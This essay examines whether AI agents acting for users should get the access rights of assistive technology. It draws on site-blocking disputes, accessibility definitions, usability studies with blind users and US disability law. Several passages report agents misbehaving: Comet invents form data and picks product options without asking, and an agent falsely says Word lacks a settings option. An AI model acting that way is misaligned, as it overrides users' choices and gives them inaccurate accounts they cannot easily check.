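# Should AI agents acting for users have the access rights of assistive technology?

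## Software between a person and a website, and the dispute over blocking it

Assistive technology is any device or program that a disabled person uses to do what an impairment would otherwise make hard or impossible. The most familiar example on the web is the screen reader, which turns what is on a screen into speech or braille and lets the user operate it by keyboard or touch. Disability law in the United States and several other countries protects people's access to websites through such tools.

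AI agents now also act between a person and a website. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out steps on a website or device, such as searching, filling in forms and buying. A customer can ask one for a pair of running shoes, and it will open a shop's site, find the shoes and pay. Many sites block these agents. The team behind Apple's Safari browser has said that agents are in effect assistive technology. If that comparison holds, a shop would have little more right to block a customer's agent than a customer's screen reader. Whether it holds depends partly on how each kind of software works and partly on what sites object to.

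### How a page reaches a person

People reach websites through a user agent, which is software, such as a browser, that fetches and presents web pages for them. The browser sends the site's server a request that includes a user-agent string, a short line of text naming the browser. The server returns code, which the browser uses to build a model of the page's elements and text, called the Document Object Model (DOM). The browser then draws the page on the screen.

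Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, describes the accessibility tree, a second structure that the browser derives from the DOM and that describes the page's text, controls and labels. Each object in the tree has properties such as a name, a role and a state. A checkout button might have the name "Place order", the role "button" and the state "enabled". The operating system passes this information to the screen reader, which says "Place order, button". When the user presses Enter, the screen reader passes the action back to the browser, and the site receives much the same request as it would from a mouse click.

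What a screen reader can say depends on how the developer built the site. If the developer made a button from an image and gave it no label, a sighted customer sees a shopping cart and clicks on it, while the screen reader may have nothing to speak but "button". The site ordinarily receives no sign that a customer is using a screen reader, because the software runs behind the browser on the user's own machine and browsers do not announce it.

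An AI agent works in a loop. The program sends the current state of the page to the AI model, the model picks a next step, the program clicks or types accordingly, and the changed page goes back to the model. Agents may read the accessibility tree, the page code or screenshots, and many combine these. According to Google's *Accessibility for agents*, agents use the tree to find the interactive elements on a page, and a missing label can stop an agent as well as a person with a visual disability. An agent that also takes screenshots can recognize the picture of the cart without the label, so it might finish a purchase that a screen reader user could not. Estimates of how reliably agents do this may not hold for long. Zecchini, who began testing browser agents in November 2025, warns in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (2026) that newer models may fix old failures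 and introduce new ones.

Screen readers and AI agents can read the same accessibility tree and press the same button. But the user of a screen reader hears the options and chooses every step, while the user of an agent states a goal and the model chooses the steps.

### Browsers, screen readers, agents and scrapers

Arguments about blocking often run several kinds of software together, and sites' own defenses do the same.

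| Software | Who chooses each step | Whose access it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The person | The person's own |
| Screen reader | The person | The person's own, through the browser |
| User-directed agent | The AI model, carrying out a task that a particular person has just given it | That person's own |
| Autonomous agent | The AI model, starting or continuing tasks without a person directing or watching each session | One person's account, or many accounts |
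| Scraper | A script or model working for whoever wants the data | Usually no customer's; it copies pages in bulk |

Scrapers cause much of the hostility toward automated visitors. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, describe an older arrangement in which sites let search engines in and received links, and therefore visitors, in return. AI companies' crawlers take the same pages to train models and generate answers, and often send no visitors back. A shopping agent is different because it acts for a customer who may buy something, but many sites have already put up barriers against automated visitors.

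A single product can fall under more than one heading in the table, as Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, does. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs in a virtual machine (in effect, a private computer in the cloud) on Meta's infrastructure. When Muse proposes an action, a separate system, Sentinel, allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Muse opens its own browser in the virtual machine, asks before it spends money and pays with a new card number for each transaction, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. A human is present if a person is attending to the agent's session and can see, stop or approve what it does. This is the case when a customer types a request and follows along on the phone, but not when a customer has told the agent to reorder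 coffee every month. A customer who types a request, pockets the phone and taps "approve" twenty minutes later falls between the two.

### How sites block

Blocking here means a site refusing to serve visitors because of the software they use, whether by technical means, contract or lawsuit.

A site can restrict agents by contract, through its terms of service. Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance in the user-agent string, and to stay on the public parts of the site, which rules out anything that needs a customer's log-in. Terms work only against those who comply or whom the site can catch. Robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists unwanted automated visitors and the pages they should leave alone, has the same weakness. Liu (2025) describes it as voluntary and unenforceable,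 and contrasts it with active blocking by intermediaries such as Cloudflare, whose servers stand in front of a website and can refuse requests. Robots.txt also requires the owner to list visitors by their user-agent names. Muse had no such name, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use to keep it out, as Manic explained in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026).

Technical barriers work even when software doesn't identify itself. Human-verification tests require the visitor to tick a box or pick out pictures. Behavioral detection scores visitors on signs such as how fast they click and which network their requests come from. An agent whose browser runs in a data center can look much like a scraper because of its network. Both methods rely on guesses about who is visiting, and they also block some people. Blind users have long had trouble with tests that depend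 on seeing a picture.

A website can sue as a last resort. Amazon is suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, but an appeals court vacated Amazon's preliminary injunction on August 4, 2026 (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

### The blocks of autumn 2026

Muse reached 730,000 downloads within five days of its release, and within weeks some websites were blocking it and rival agents. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, points to security concerns, manual blocks by particular companies, and detection systems that mistake agents for scrapers. To the user, these all look the same because the task fails in each case.

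Amazon asked Meta to remove it from the Muse assistant entirely, then blocked Muse from its store on September 20, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent when it made purchases and could open a customer's account pages and order history if the customer asked. To Amazon, this meant "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts" (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). Amazon also has a commercial stake, because it has been testing its own agent, Buy For Me, which shops on other companies' websites, as Digiday reported in late 2025.

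On October 13, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would keep outside agents out of customer accounts because they were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). The bank's spokesperson described a narrower policy. JPMorgan stops agents that log in with a customer's banking credentials, but it supports data sharing that the customer authorizes through open-banking providers, which pass account data between companies. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, objected in particular to agents that use shared credentials and read the screen to move money, and warned that customers who hand over their credentials might be liable for the result, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary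 of Parvez's article.

Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said that a given agent might try to log in 30 to 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). That is very few for a large brokerage, and Wurster took it as a sign that clients have little interest in handing over their credentials. But Muse was only seven weeks old at the time, so the number may rise. Schwab does let AI models connect through a channel where it controls the log-in and they cannot move money. Its rival Robinhood announced in May that customers could connect outside agents and let them trade without approving each transaction.

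Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program, according to The Verge's report of October 17, which Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that Yelp's refusal to admit other agents may be about charging for access rather than a matter of principle.

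The Verge reported that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets for users. According to InternetUA, Delta said that it had no integration for bookings by outside agents, and it did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any particular tool. An agent may therefore fail at Delta because the airline blocks it, or because the airline never built a way for agents to book. The Verge also reported that users had found that Cars.com and Amtrak no longer worked with their agents, but the cause is unknown.

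The clearest case of accidental blocking happened at Walmart, a Meta retail partner that wants Muse's customers. Muse still ran into the site's verification checks, which Walmart said it had not designed to stop AI assistants. A rule against deliberate refusal would not have helped Muse users there. Screen-reader users often face the same problem, as they are usually shut out by a developer's neglect rather than a deliberate decision.

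### The argument by analogy

Meta's answer to the blocks, in Neely's summary, was that a site that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. That is close to what advocates for blind users would say about a screen reader. Spelled out, the argument from one to the other has four premises:

1. Sites should not shut out assistive technology.
2. The reason is that assistive technology carries out the user's own access, and not only that the user is disabled.
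3. A user-directed agent also carries out the user's own access.
4. Agents bring no extra harm large enough to justify treating them differently.

If all four premises are true, sites should not shut out user-directed agents either. The conclusion does not extend to autonomous agents or scrapers without further argument, because the third premise does not cover them.

Few people would dispute the first premise, at least in principle. The argument depends mainly on the second. If screen readers are protected only because their users are disabled, a blind customer's agent might still qualify as another aid, but the comparison would not support access for the agent of a sighted customer who finds shopping tedious. Anyone who wants a general right for users has to show that screen readers are protected for a reason that applies to all users.

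When Amazon refers to an undisclosed third party, it is denying the third premise. The objection has some merit. A screen reader runs on the customer's own computer and sends data to nobody, while Muse runs on Meta's machines. As Deutscher notes, Meta could in theory see the data inside until it releases a version that makes this impossible. However, the customer chose the shoes and pays for them.

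The fourth premise is partly empirical. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare counts 14 problems that agents create and argues that websites bear nearly all of them. Cloudflare has an interest in the answer because it sells websites protection from unwanted automated traffic. Part of the complaint is that a site sees only the agent, so if one user of a shared agent commits fraud, the site may be unable to block that user without blocking everyone else. Better identification could reduce this harm. Rijo describes a Hashed User ID, a coded identifier that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent, and Meta is developing a protocol with the software company Sierra that would let personal agents identify themselves and show the customer's permission. The banks' conduct also suggests that better identification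 would help. Schwab and JPMorgan both let outside software reach customer data by routes they approve, so they object mainly to agents that use a borrowed password and to any agent that moves money.

### Five test cases

Any rule about agents will look reasonable for some users and absurd for others, so it helps to choose a few example users before considering the rules. The users below all use the same agent on the same shopping site.

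A blind shopper using a screen reader reaches the checkout, where the payment button has no label. The shopper hands the task to an AI agent, which recognizes the button from a screenshot and completes the order. The agent provides the access that the screen reader would have provided if the button had been labeled.

The watching shopper is sighted and could use the checkout without help, but prefers to let the agent do it while following every step on the screen, ready to stop it. The site may receive the same requests as it does from the blind shopper's agent, and the only difference is the shopper's reason for using one.

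The overnight shopper is the same person, but schedules the agent to buy the shoes when a sale begins at three in the morning, then goes to bed. The account, the card and the wish to buy are still the shopper's, but nobody is there to notice if the agent orders the wrong size or ten pairs.

The reseller runs 500 sessions of the agent at once to buy up the sale stock and resell it at a profit. The reseller literally directs all of them, and could even claim to be present, with 500 windows open. A rule that protects the watching shopper but not the reseller has to distinguish between them using facts that a site can check.

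The last user cannot supervise the agent. A disability, such as a severe cognitive impairment or an illness that causes exhaustion within minutes, makes it impossible for this person to follow the agent's steps or judge them as they happen. From the site's side, this case looks the same as the overnight shopper's, with an agent working and nobody watching. Yet this user may need the agent more than any of the others, and a rule that protects agents only when a human is present would exclude them.

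## What makes something assistive technology

Whether an AI agent counts as assistive technology depends on the definition used. Under the US Assistive Technology Act, which funds state programs that help disabled people get equipment, it depends mainly on who uses the product. Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the technical standard behind most web accessibility rules, it depends on who the product is intended for. In the World Health Organization's usage, it depends on what the product does for a person's functioning.

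### Three definitions

The Act defines an assistive technology device as any item, piece of equipment or product system "used to" increase, maintain or improve what people with disabilities can do. The device can be bought in an ordinary shop or custom-made. A kitchen timer qualifies if someone with a memory impairment uses it as a reminder to take a pill.

*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, describes the Act as covering technology "intended to" do this. That change of wording could exclude the kitchen timer, which nobody intended for people with memory impairments. The Act itself is a little ambiguous, because its separate entry for assistive technology in general covers technology "designed to be utilized" in an assistive device or service.

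WCAG defines assistive technology as hardware or software that works as a user agent, or alongside a mainstream one, to meet needs of disabled users that mainstream user agents do not. Its examples include screen readers, screen magnifiers, speech recognition and alternative keyboards. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes WCAG, says in a note that the line between assistive technology and mainstream user agents is not absolute, since ordinary browsers also have features for disabled users. It distinguishes the two by audience, with mainstream software meant for a broad public and assistive technology for a narrow group of people with specific disabilities.

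The WHO uses "assistive technology" to mean assistive products and the systems and services related to them. An assistive product helps maintain or improve a person's functioning in cognition, communication, hearing, mobility, self-care or vision. The WHO's examples include wheelchairs, hearing aids, eyeglasses and pill organizers, and it counts many older people among the users, whether or not they would call themselves disabled. Under this broad definition, the WHO and UNICEF estimated in 2022 that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product. In an earlier list of priority products, the WHO also required that a product's primary purpose be to help a person function, which would exclude many general-purpose gadgets.

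### The same agent in different hands

The blind shopper needs the agent because the site's payment button has no label, while the watching shopper uses the same agent on the same site by preference. The table applies each definition to both shoppers and to some more familiar aids.

| Case | Assistive Technology Act | WCAG | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind shopper's agent | Yes | Doubtful, because its maker aims it at everyone | Yes, unless helping people function must be its primary purpose |
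| Watching shopper's agent | No | No | No |
| Eyeglasses | Only if the wearer counts as disabled | No, because they are not a web tool | Yes |
| Dictation | Yes for someone who cannot type, no for someone in a hurry | Yes for software made for disabled users, doubtful for a phone's built-in feature | Yes for someone who cannot type |
| Human reader | No | No | No |

The WHO lists eyeglasses as a standard example of assistive technology, but most pairs probably fall outside the Act's definition. US disability law generally judges a person's eyesight with ordinary glasses on, and most wearers then see well enough not to count as disabled.

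The helper who most resembles an AI agent is a human reader, someone who looks at a page for a blind customer and reports what is there. Readers fail all three tests for assistive technology because a person is not a product. US disability law recognizes them instead as auxiliary aids and services.

Under the audience test, the same AI model can also, oddly, count as assistive technology in one program but not in another. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave blind people access to OpenAI's GPT-5 through OLLA, a program they had built to work with screen readers. OLLA takes a command in ordinary language, lets the model operate the computer, and reports each action in sound. Under WCAG's approach, OLLA has a good claim to be assistive technology, while GPT-5 in an ordinary agent does not, even though the model would be making the same clicks.

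Each definition of assistive technology requires the user to have a disability or at least some difficulty in functioning. None covers a shopper who watches an agent complete a checkout merely because doing it themselves is tedious. Taken literally, the claim that agents are assistive technology is therefore true for only a minority of users.

In practice, many people without disabilities use the same tools as disabled people. In the survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analyze, 842 people used AI captions, and 315 of them had no disability. Of the 622 who used AI to describe images or read text aloud, about a quarter had no disability. Blind and low-vision users relied on these image and text tools much more, with 51 percent using them at least once a day, compared with 9 percent of sighted users. Nobody has to prove they are deaf to turn on captions. A sighted person can also shop with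 a screen reader, and no site operator would object or even notice. Site operators therefore already tolerate screen readers regardless of who uses them, though this may only be because it costs them nothing extra.

### Willison and Roselli

Even if the watching shopper's agent is not assistive technology, it might be like assistive technology in the ways that matter. Two writers on the web briefly disagreed about this in October 2025, after OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent.

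OpenAI advised website owners to add ARIA tags so that its agent could use their sites better. ARIA is a set of attributes that developers put in a page's code to tell screen readers what a control is and what state it is in. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison took the advice as a reminder that agents "share many of the characteristics of assistive technologies" and benefit from the same features of a page. In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (2025), the accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli linked to Willison's post and disagreed with that sentence but gave no reason.

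Willison was making a passing remark about markup and did not discuss a right of access. In the same post, Willison found the security and privacy risks of browser agents "insurmountably high" and complained that the main defense seemed to be having the user watch the agent the whole time.

As a remark about markup, it is well supported. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes a test by AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility services, in which AI agents made 1,560 attempts at tasks on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility problems, agents completed 31 percent of the tasks before fixes and 96 percent afterward. AudioEye profits from such a result, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase. The result also fits what Google tells developers about missing labels.

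However, an AI agent is not assistive technology just because it needs the same labels. Scrapers and search engines can also read the accessibility tree. A delivery robot needs a smooth sidewalk as much as a wheelchair does, but it is not a mobility aid.

Roselli uses delivery robots to make a different point, that they clog the sidewalk and get in the way of the wheelchair. Most of the post is about how this could happen on the web. Developers are supposed to use ARIA only where ordinary HTML cannot describe a control, and sites that use it tend to be less accessible, partly because developers often get it wrong. Marketers have stuffed the text descriptions of images with keywords for decades, and Roselli expects them to do the same to ARIA labels if they come to believe that agents choose products by reading them. A blind customer would then have to listen to an advertisement to find out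 what a button does. In a June 2026 update, Roselli pointed to WebAIM's yearly survey of a million home pages as a sign that accessibility was getting worse, partly because of ARIA misuse.

The survey does not show that agents caused the decline, and demand from agents could also make sites more accessible. A shop that ignored blind customers for years may label its payment button once the missing label loses it sales made through agents. Still, Roselli's worry reveals a gap in the analogy between agents and screen readers. Screen readers are made for blind customers, but a company that makes agents for everyone may not think about blind users at all. iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI’s New Atlas Browser on Mac* tested Atlas with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, and found that the window for importing data from another browser contained a control that VoiceOver could announce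 only as "button". Atlas lasted nine months, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Browsers Are Backward Because Agents Never Needed The Visual Layer*.

### Conveying a page and making choices

The more serious difference is that an agent may choose which parts of a page the user learns about, while a screen reader leaves that choice to the user. Suppose a shop lists 60 pairs of running shoes. A screen reader will go through all 60, with names and prices, in the order they appear in the shop's code. This is slow, but the customer decides when to stop. An agent asked for "good running shoes under $100" may return three pairs, picked by some standard of its own, and a customer who cannot see the page has no easy way to know what the other 57 were.

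Screen readers also change the content they convey. They turn a two-dimensional page into a single line of speech, drop things such as color and layout that a sighted customer would take in at once, and skip images that the developer has marked as decoration. But they follow fixed rules that users learn, and a user who suspects that something is missing can go back and explore. More important, a screen reader never presses a button that the user has not chosen to press.

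AI agents can make choices for their users. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *“Zooming In” on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched a man with low vision use Perplexity's Comet browser by voice. When he asked it to fill in a form on a government website, Comet entered made-up data without asking him to confirm it. When he was configuring a product on a shopping site, Comet did not mention one of the available options and chose for him. A screen reader can also fail to mention an option if the developer labeled it badly, but it cannot select one for the user.

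Screen readers are getting harder to distinguish from AI agents because they are acquiring AI features. *Accessibility and the agentic web*, an account of online shopping by Watson, a blind accessibility consultant, describes a screen reader that can ask ChatGPT or Claude what a product photo shows. The model has to choose which details to mention, such as the ribbing on a sweater, and it may describe ribbing that isn't there. Watson accepts this risk because an invented description leaves a blind shopper no worse off than having no description. That reasoning works for a sweater the shopper can return, but not for a medicine label. One participant in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey asked an AI tool how to use a skin medication and was told to chew four tablets twice a day.

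Some accepted aids also choose what to say, so an agent that does this differs from them in degree. An agent differs more from a screen reader when it chooses what to do.

### The comparison with human readers and interpreters

Defenders of the analogy can argue that disabled people have long relied on helpers who use judgment. Someone reading a menu to a blind diner says that there are eight salads and asks whether the diner wants to hear them, instead of reciting every dish. Sign-language interpreters have to decide what the speaker meant, because the two languages have different grammars and cannot be translated word by word. People still accept that the diner read the menu and that the deaf person attended the meeting.

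Watson writes that a personal shopping assistant in a department store is about the only way for a blind person to shop for clothes independently. Watson compares this to CoBrowse, an agent on the shopping platform Innosearch. CoBrowse can search for a product, filter the results, leave out particular stores, add an item to the basket and apply a coupon, but it leaves the final checkout to the customer. The human assistant and the agent both choose which clothes to show the customer, at the customer's request.

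The reply defeats the objection that anything which exercises judgment cannot be an aid, but it is a weaker defense of what agents actually do. Under US disability regulations, a qualified reader or interpreter must be accurate and impartial, which limits the judgment they may exercise. An interpreter may choose between two ways of putting a question, but may not answer it. A reader who filled in a blind person's government form with invented details would be doing the job badly, or committing fraud. Comet exceeded that limit when it made up entries, although its user's wish to have the form filled in was ordinary.

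Impartiality is the harder standard for agents to meet. A friend reading out the list of running shoes has no stake in which pair sells. An agent's maker may have partnerships with some shops, as Meta does with Walmart, and the user cannot tell from three recommendations whether a partnership influenced them. A store's personal shopper has a similar bias, but the customer knows that the personal shopper works for the store.

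An agent's status as an aid seems to depend on whether the user knowingly handed over the decision. If the user says "pick any black pair in my size", the agent's choice carries out the instruction. If the agent silently settles a question the user did not know existed, it has taken a decision away from the user. The same agent can do both in one session, so its status may vary from step to step.

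Human help also has drawbacks that are often overlooked in this comparison. In research by the American Foundation for the Blind, participants who ran into digital barriers turned to unpaid sighted helpers 23 percent of the time, and the helpers spent an average of 12 minutes on each barrier. The help usually worked, but in about a quarter of the descriptions, participants mentioned relying too much on people around them. An agent that gets a blind shopper past an unlabeled button might give that person less control than a working screen reader would, but more than they would have if a neighbor took over the keyboard.

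Whether people prefer an AI tool to a human reader can depend on privacy. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60 percent of people who used AI descriptions would prefer an AI tool for sensitive material if it neither saved nor shared the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17 percent of disabled users and 28 percent of nondisabled users preferred it. An agent that runs in its maker's cloud may be too close to the second case for many of its users.

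### How well agents do the job

A device does not have to work perfectly to be assistive technology, and even a cheap hearing aid qualifies. But the case for protecting agents' access would be weak if they gave disabled people little help, and researchers have only begun to measure how much they help.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kodandaram and colleagues, who had eight blind screen-reader users use OLLA on their own computers for three weeks and encouraged them to give it at least ten commands a day. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Zoom. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 fully completed 52.5 percent of the commands, made some progress on 34.3 percent and failed at 13.2 percent.

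The researchers then ran the same commands with four other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5 percent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9 percent, and two smaller open models, UI-TARS-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, both just under 40 percent. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude was small enough to be due to chance.

The agents did well when the command matched a visible control, such as one for changing the font. They did worse when the control was hidden behind a menu or the command had several requirements. When asked to set the font to Arial and the size to 14, an agent sometimes changed only the font. When asked to save a file as a PDF, one chose the right format but never pressed Save. Some failures would be very hard for a blind user to catch, such as when an agent could not find Word's custom margin settings and reported that Word had no such option.

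When GPT-5 made progress on a task but did not finish it, it completed 68 percent of the necessary steps on average. This partial work saves a sighted user time, but a blind user first has to find out where the agent stopped and what it changed.

The participants wanted help short of full automation. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Another did not always want the agent to do the whole task, and others wanted to hear which options were available or learn how to do the task themselves next time. They wanted something closer to a screen reader that gives good advice than to an agent that takes over. Such a tool does seem to help. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AskEase, which guides screen-reader users through unfamiliar computer tasks. Participants in that study completed an average of 1.5 of two tasks with AskEase, compared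 with 0.5 with the tools they would otherwise use.

The 52.5 percent success rate was measured with GPT-5, which was a year old when the study appeared, and newer models may well do better. The study did not test websites, where pages change as the user scrolls and site owners may try to keep agents out. Some participants avoided banking and passwords, and some gave up on kinds of task that had failed before, so the rate covers only what they were willing to try. The reported range of 49.8 to 55.3 percent treats the 1,258 commands as independent, but they came from only eight people and reduce to 304 distinct tasks, so the true range for blind users in general must be wider.

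The study also did not measure how the participants would have done with their screen readers alone. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, give a rough idea of how people manage without an agent. They gave eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people 60 computer tasks. The sighted group succeeded on 99 percent, and the blind and low-vision group succeeded on 85 percent but took more than twice as long. Because the two studies used different tasks, comparing 85 percent with 52.5 percent does not show that agents are worse than screen readers. The result does suggest that many everyday tasks are slow but possible for blind users, and an unreliable agent may not be worth using for those. All eight blind or low-vision participants failed to record part of the screen, which needed keyboard shortcuts they did not know, so an agent that succeeded at this even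 half the time would clearly have helped them.

Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility*, compared a conversational browsing system with a screen reader in an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision participants. According to A11y explained, participants did better at their tasks and had a better experience with the conversational system. This is the best sign so far that software of this kind can do a screen reader's job. But the researchers built the system as a prototype for blind and low-vision users, and they favor tools that users trust over powerful autonomous ones, so their result is little evidence about a general shopping agent like Muse.

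Shopping has been studied less. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked 12 Korean adults who were blind or had severe low vision to shop on a real site, Naver Shopping, through OpenAI's Operator agent. A researcher ran part of the system behind the scenes, as is common when testing an interface that doesn't fully work yet. The test could therefore show what shoppers want from an agent, but not how reliable the agent was on its own.

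The session that Colazzo and Anzillotti observed at the Politecnico di Milano in May 2026 was smaller still, with one participant, a 31-year-old computer engineer who normally magnifies the screen and inverts its colors. He had never used Comet, a browser whose underlying model the researchers do not name. He liked how easily he could talk to Comet and was optimistic about such browsers, even though it had invented form data. When Comet went silent for a while, he knew it was still working because he could just make out a colored animation around the page. A fully blind user would have had no sign of this. The session shows that an agent can invent data, but one person's experience cannot show how often that happens.

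In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures come from how developers design agents. They base their argument on 778 examples of tasks in which blind and low-vision people need assistance, drawn from 417 publications from 2012 to 2025. They did not run any agent on these tasks, so the examples don't measure how often agents fail. Only 100 of the examples concern operating websites, documents and apps, while 253 are about moving around safely.

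Hu and colleagues argue that developers assume the user can glance at the screen, notice a mistake and undo it. A blind user often cannot, so a confident wrong answer does more damage. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey gives this some support. Among people who used AI descriptions, 21 percent of blind and low-vision users had suffered from a mistake, compared with 9 percent of nondisabled users, though blind users also relied on the tool far more often. Hu and colleagues also claim that more capable models alone will not solve the problem. This is less certain, because a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes does a tenth as much damage, even if the user can check none of them. But people trust a tool more as it improves, and may start using it for tax forms as well as shopping, so the remaining mistakes could each do more damage.

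Every participant in these tests of agents had impaired vision. None of the tests was about people who cannot use their hands, people with a severe cognitive impairment, or people with an illness that quickly exhausts them. Some people in the last group cannot supervise an agent at all. Blind participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything important, but that safeguard would help little if the user were too ill to follow the question.

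## What disability law requires of websites toward assistive software

Disability law gives rights to disabled people, not to the screen readers or AI agents they use. In the United States, a disabled person has a fairly strong claim to pages that work with assistive technology, but a much weaker claim to use particular software on a site whose operator does not want it.

### What a business owes a disabled customer

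The main US law is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. It protects people with an impairment that "substantially limits one or more major life activities" (Anderson and Zhu, 2024, *The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Public Accommodations in Web Services*). Title I covers employment, Title II covers state and local government, and Title III covers public accommodations, meaning businesses and nonprofits open to the public. Title III gives the blind shopper rights against a shoe shop that the watching shopper lacks. The Act also protects people and companies that a business turns away because of a disabled person they are associated with. Meta could hardly rely on this, since a shop that blocks Muse does so because Muse is an agent, usually without knowing whether the customer is blind.

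Title III requires a business to make reasonable modifications, which are changes to its ordinary rules that a disabled customer needs to get its goods or services. A shop that bans food might have to let a diabetic customer eat a snack. The business can refuse if it shows that the change would "fundamentally alter the nature" of what it offers, according to the regulations in eCFR's *Specific Requirements* as of July 2026. High cost is not a separate defense here, but it can make a modification unreasonable.

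A business must also provide auxiliary aids and services where a disabled customer needs them for effective communication. Examples in the regulations include qualified readers, braille and screen reader software. The help required depends on what the business has to communicate. A clerk reading a price tag aloud may be enough for a customer buying shoes, but a customer taking out a mortgage may need more. The business can refuse an aid that would fundamentally alter its service or cause an undue burden (significant difficulty or expense).

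The business should consult the customer, but it makes the final choice of aid, as long as the aid works, arrives in time and protects the customer's privacy and independence. A blind shopper therefore cannot use this duty to insist on an AI agent if the shop offers another aid that works. Under Title II, by contrast, a government body must give "primary consideration" to the aid the disabled person asks for.

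Businesses do not have to supply personal devices such as hearing aids, so a shop would not have to buy anyone an agent. But a blind shopper who already has an agent is asking the shop to stop blocking it. That is a request to change a rule, so it fits the duty to make reasonable modifications better than the duty to provide auxiliary aids.

The regulations also forbid eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the business can show that the criteria are necessary. A rule that every visitor must operate the site by hand might do this. Safety requirements are lawful if they are necessary and based on actual risks rather than speculation. A company that called agents dangerous without having had any trouble from them might not meet this standard.

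A customer who wins under Title III gets a court order to end the discrimination, but no damages. Only the Attorney General can seek damages and civil penalties under the Act. Some state laws allow damages, which is one reason plaintiffs often prefer state courts.

### Whether these duties apply to websites

Congress passed the ADA before most people had heard of the web, and the Act does not mention websites. Title III lists 12 categories of business and repeatedly calls them places, offices or establishments. Anderson and Zhu quote a judge who thought Congress would not have used the clumsy phrase "office of an accountant or lawyer" if it had meant to cover accounting and law firms wherever they did business.

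Some courts have concluded that Title III of the ADA generally does not cover private websites, and others that it does. Many take a middle position, holding that it covers a website only if the site is connected to a physical place. The dispute therefore matters most for businesses that exist only online, according to *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* by Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues.

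WebAIM, an accessibility organization, treats the National Federation of the Blind's suit against Target as an early turning point. The Federation sued in 2006, and Target settled in 2008 and promised to improve its site, so the court never issued a final ruling. Later courts have disagreed about whether disability law covers businesses' websites. In *Colon v. HY Supplies, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss a blind customer's suit against a company that sells salon supplies through its website. But a California appeals court ruled against a customer whose screen reader did not work on a cleaning-products company's site, because the company had no physical shops (Troutman Pepper, *California Appeals Court Determines ADA Not Applicable to E-Commerce Websites*, 2022).

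Whether a website must be accessible can depend on where the customer sues, as two rulings from August 2026 show. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim against the web host GoDaddy because the company had no physical location for customers (Nakata, 2026, *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*). A federal court in Florida ruled for a blind man against a clothing store without closely examining how the website related to the store. The Florida ruling has little weight as a precedent because it was a default judgment.

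The Department of Justice has long held that the ADA applies to business websites, but it has never set a technical standard for them. Vu, a lawyer at Seyfarth, which advises businesses on the ADA, expects no new Title III rules in the remaining two years of the Trump administration. Private plaintiffs do most of the enforcing, and they filed 5,006 federal Title III suits over websites and physical premises in the first half of 2026.

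### The delayed rule for government websites

Government websites have a clearer standard, though governments do not have to meet it yet. In 2024, the Department of Justice adopted a rule under Title II that requires state and local governments to make their websites and apps conform to WCAG 2.1 at the middle of its three levels. Larger governments had until April 24, 2026. Four days before that deadline, the Department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to April 26, 2027, and gave places with fewer than 50,000 people until April 26, 2028.

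The Department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. It cited a member of Congress who had written that current tools, including generative AI, could not reliably make science and mathematics materials accessible without human oversight. It also criticized its own 2024 rule for linking to web pages that could change after publication, which left governments unsure what they had to do.

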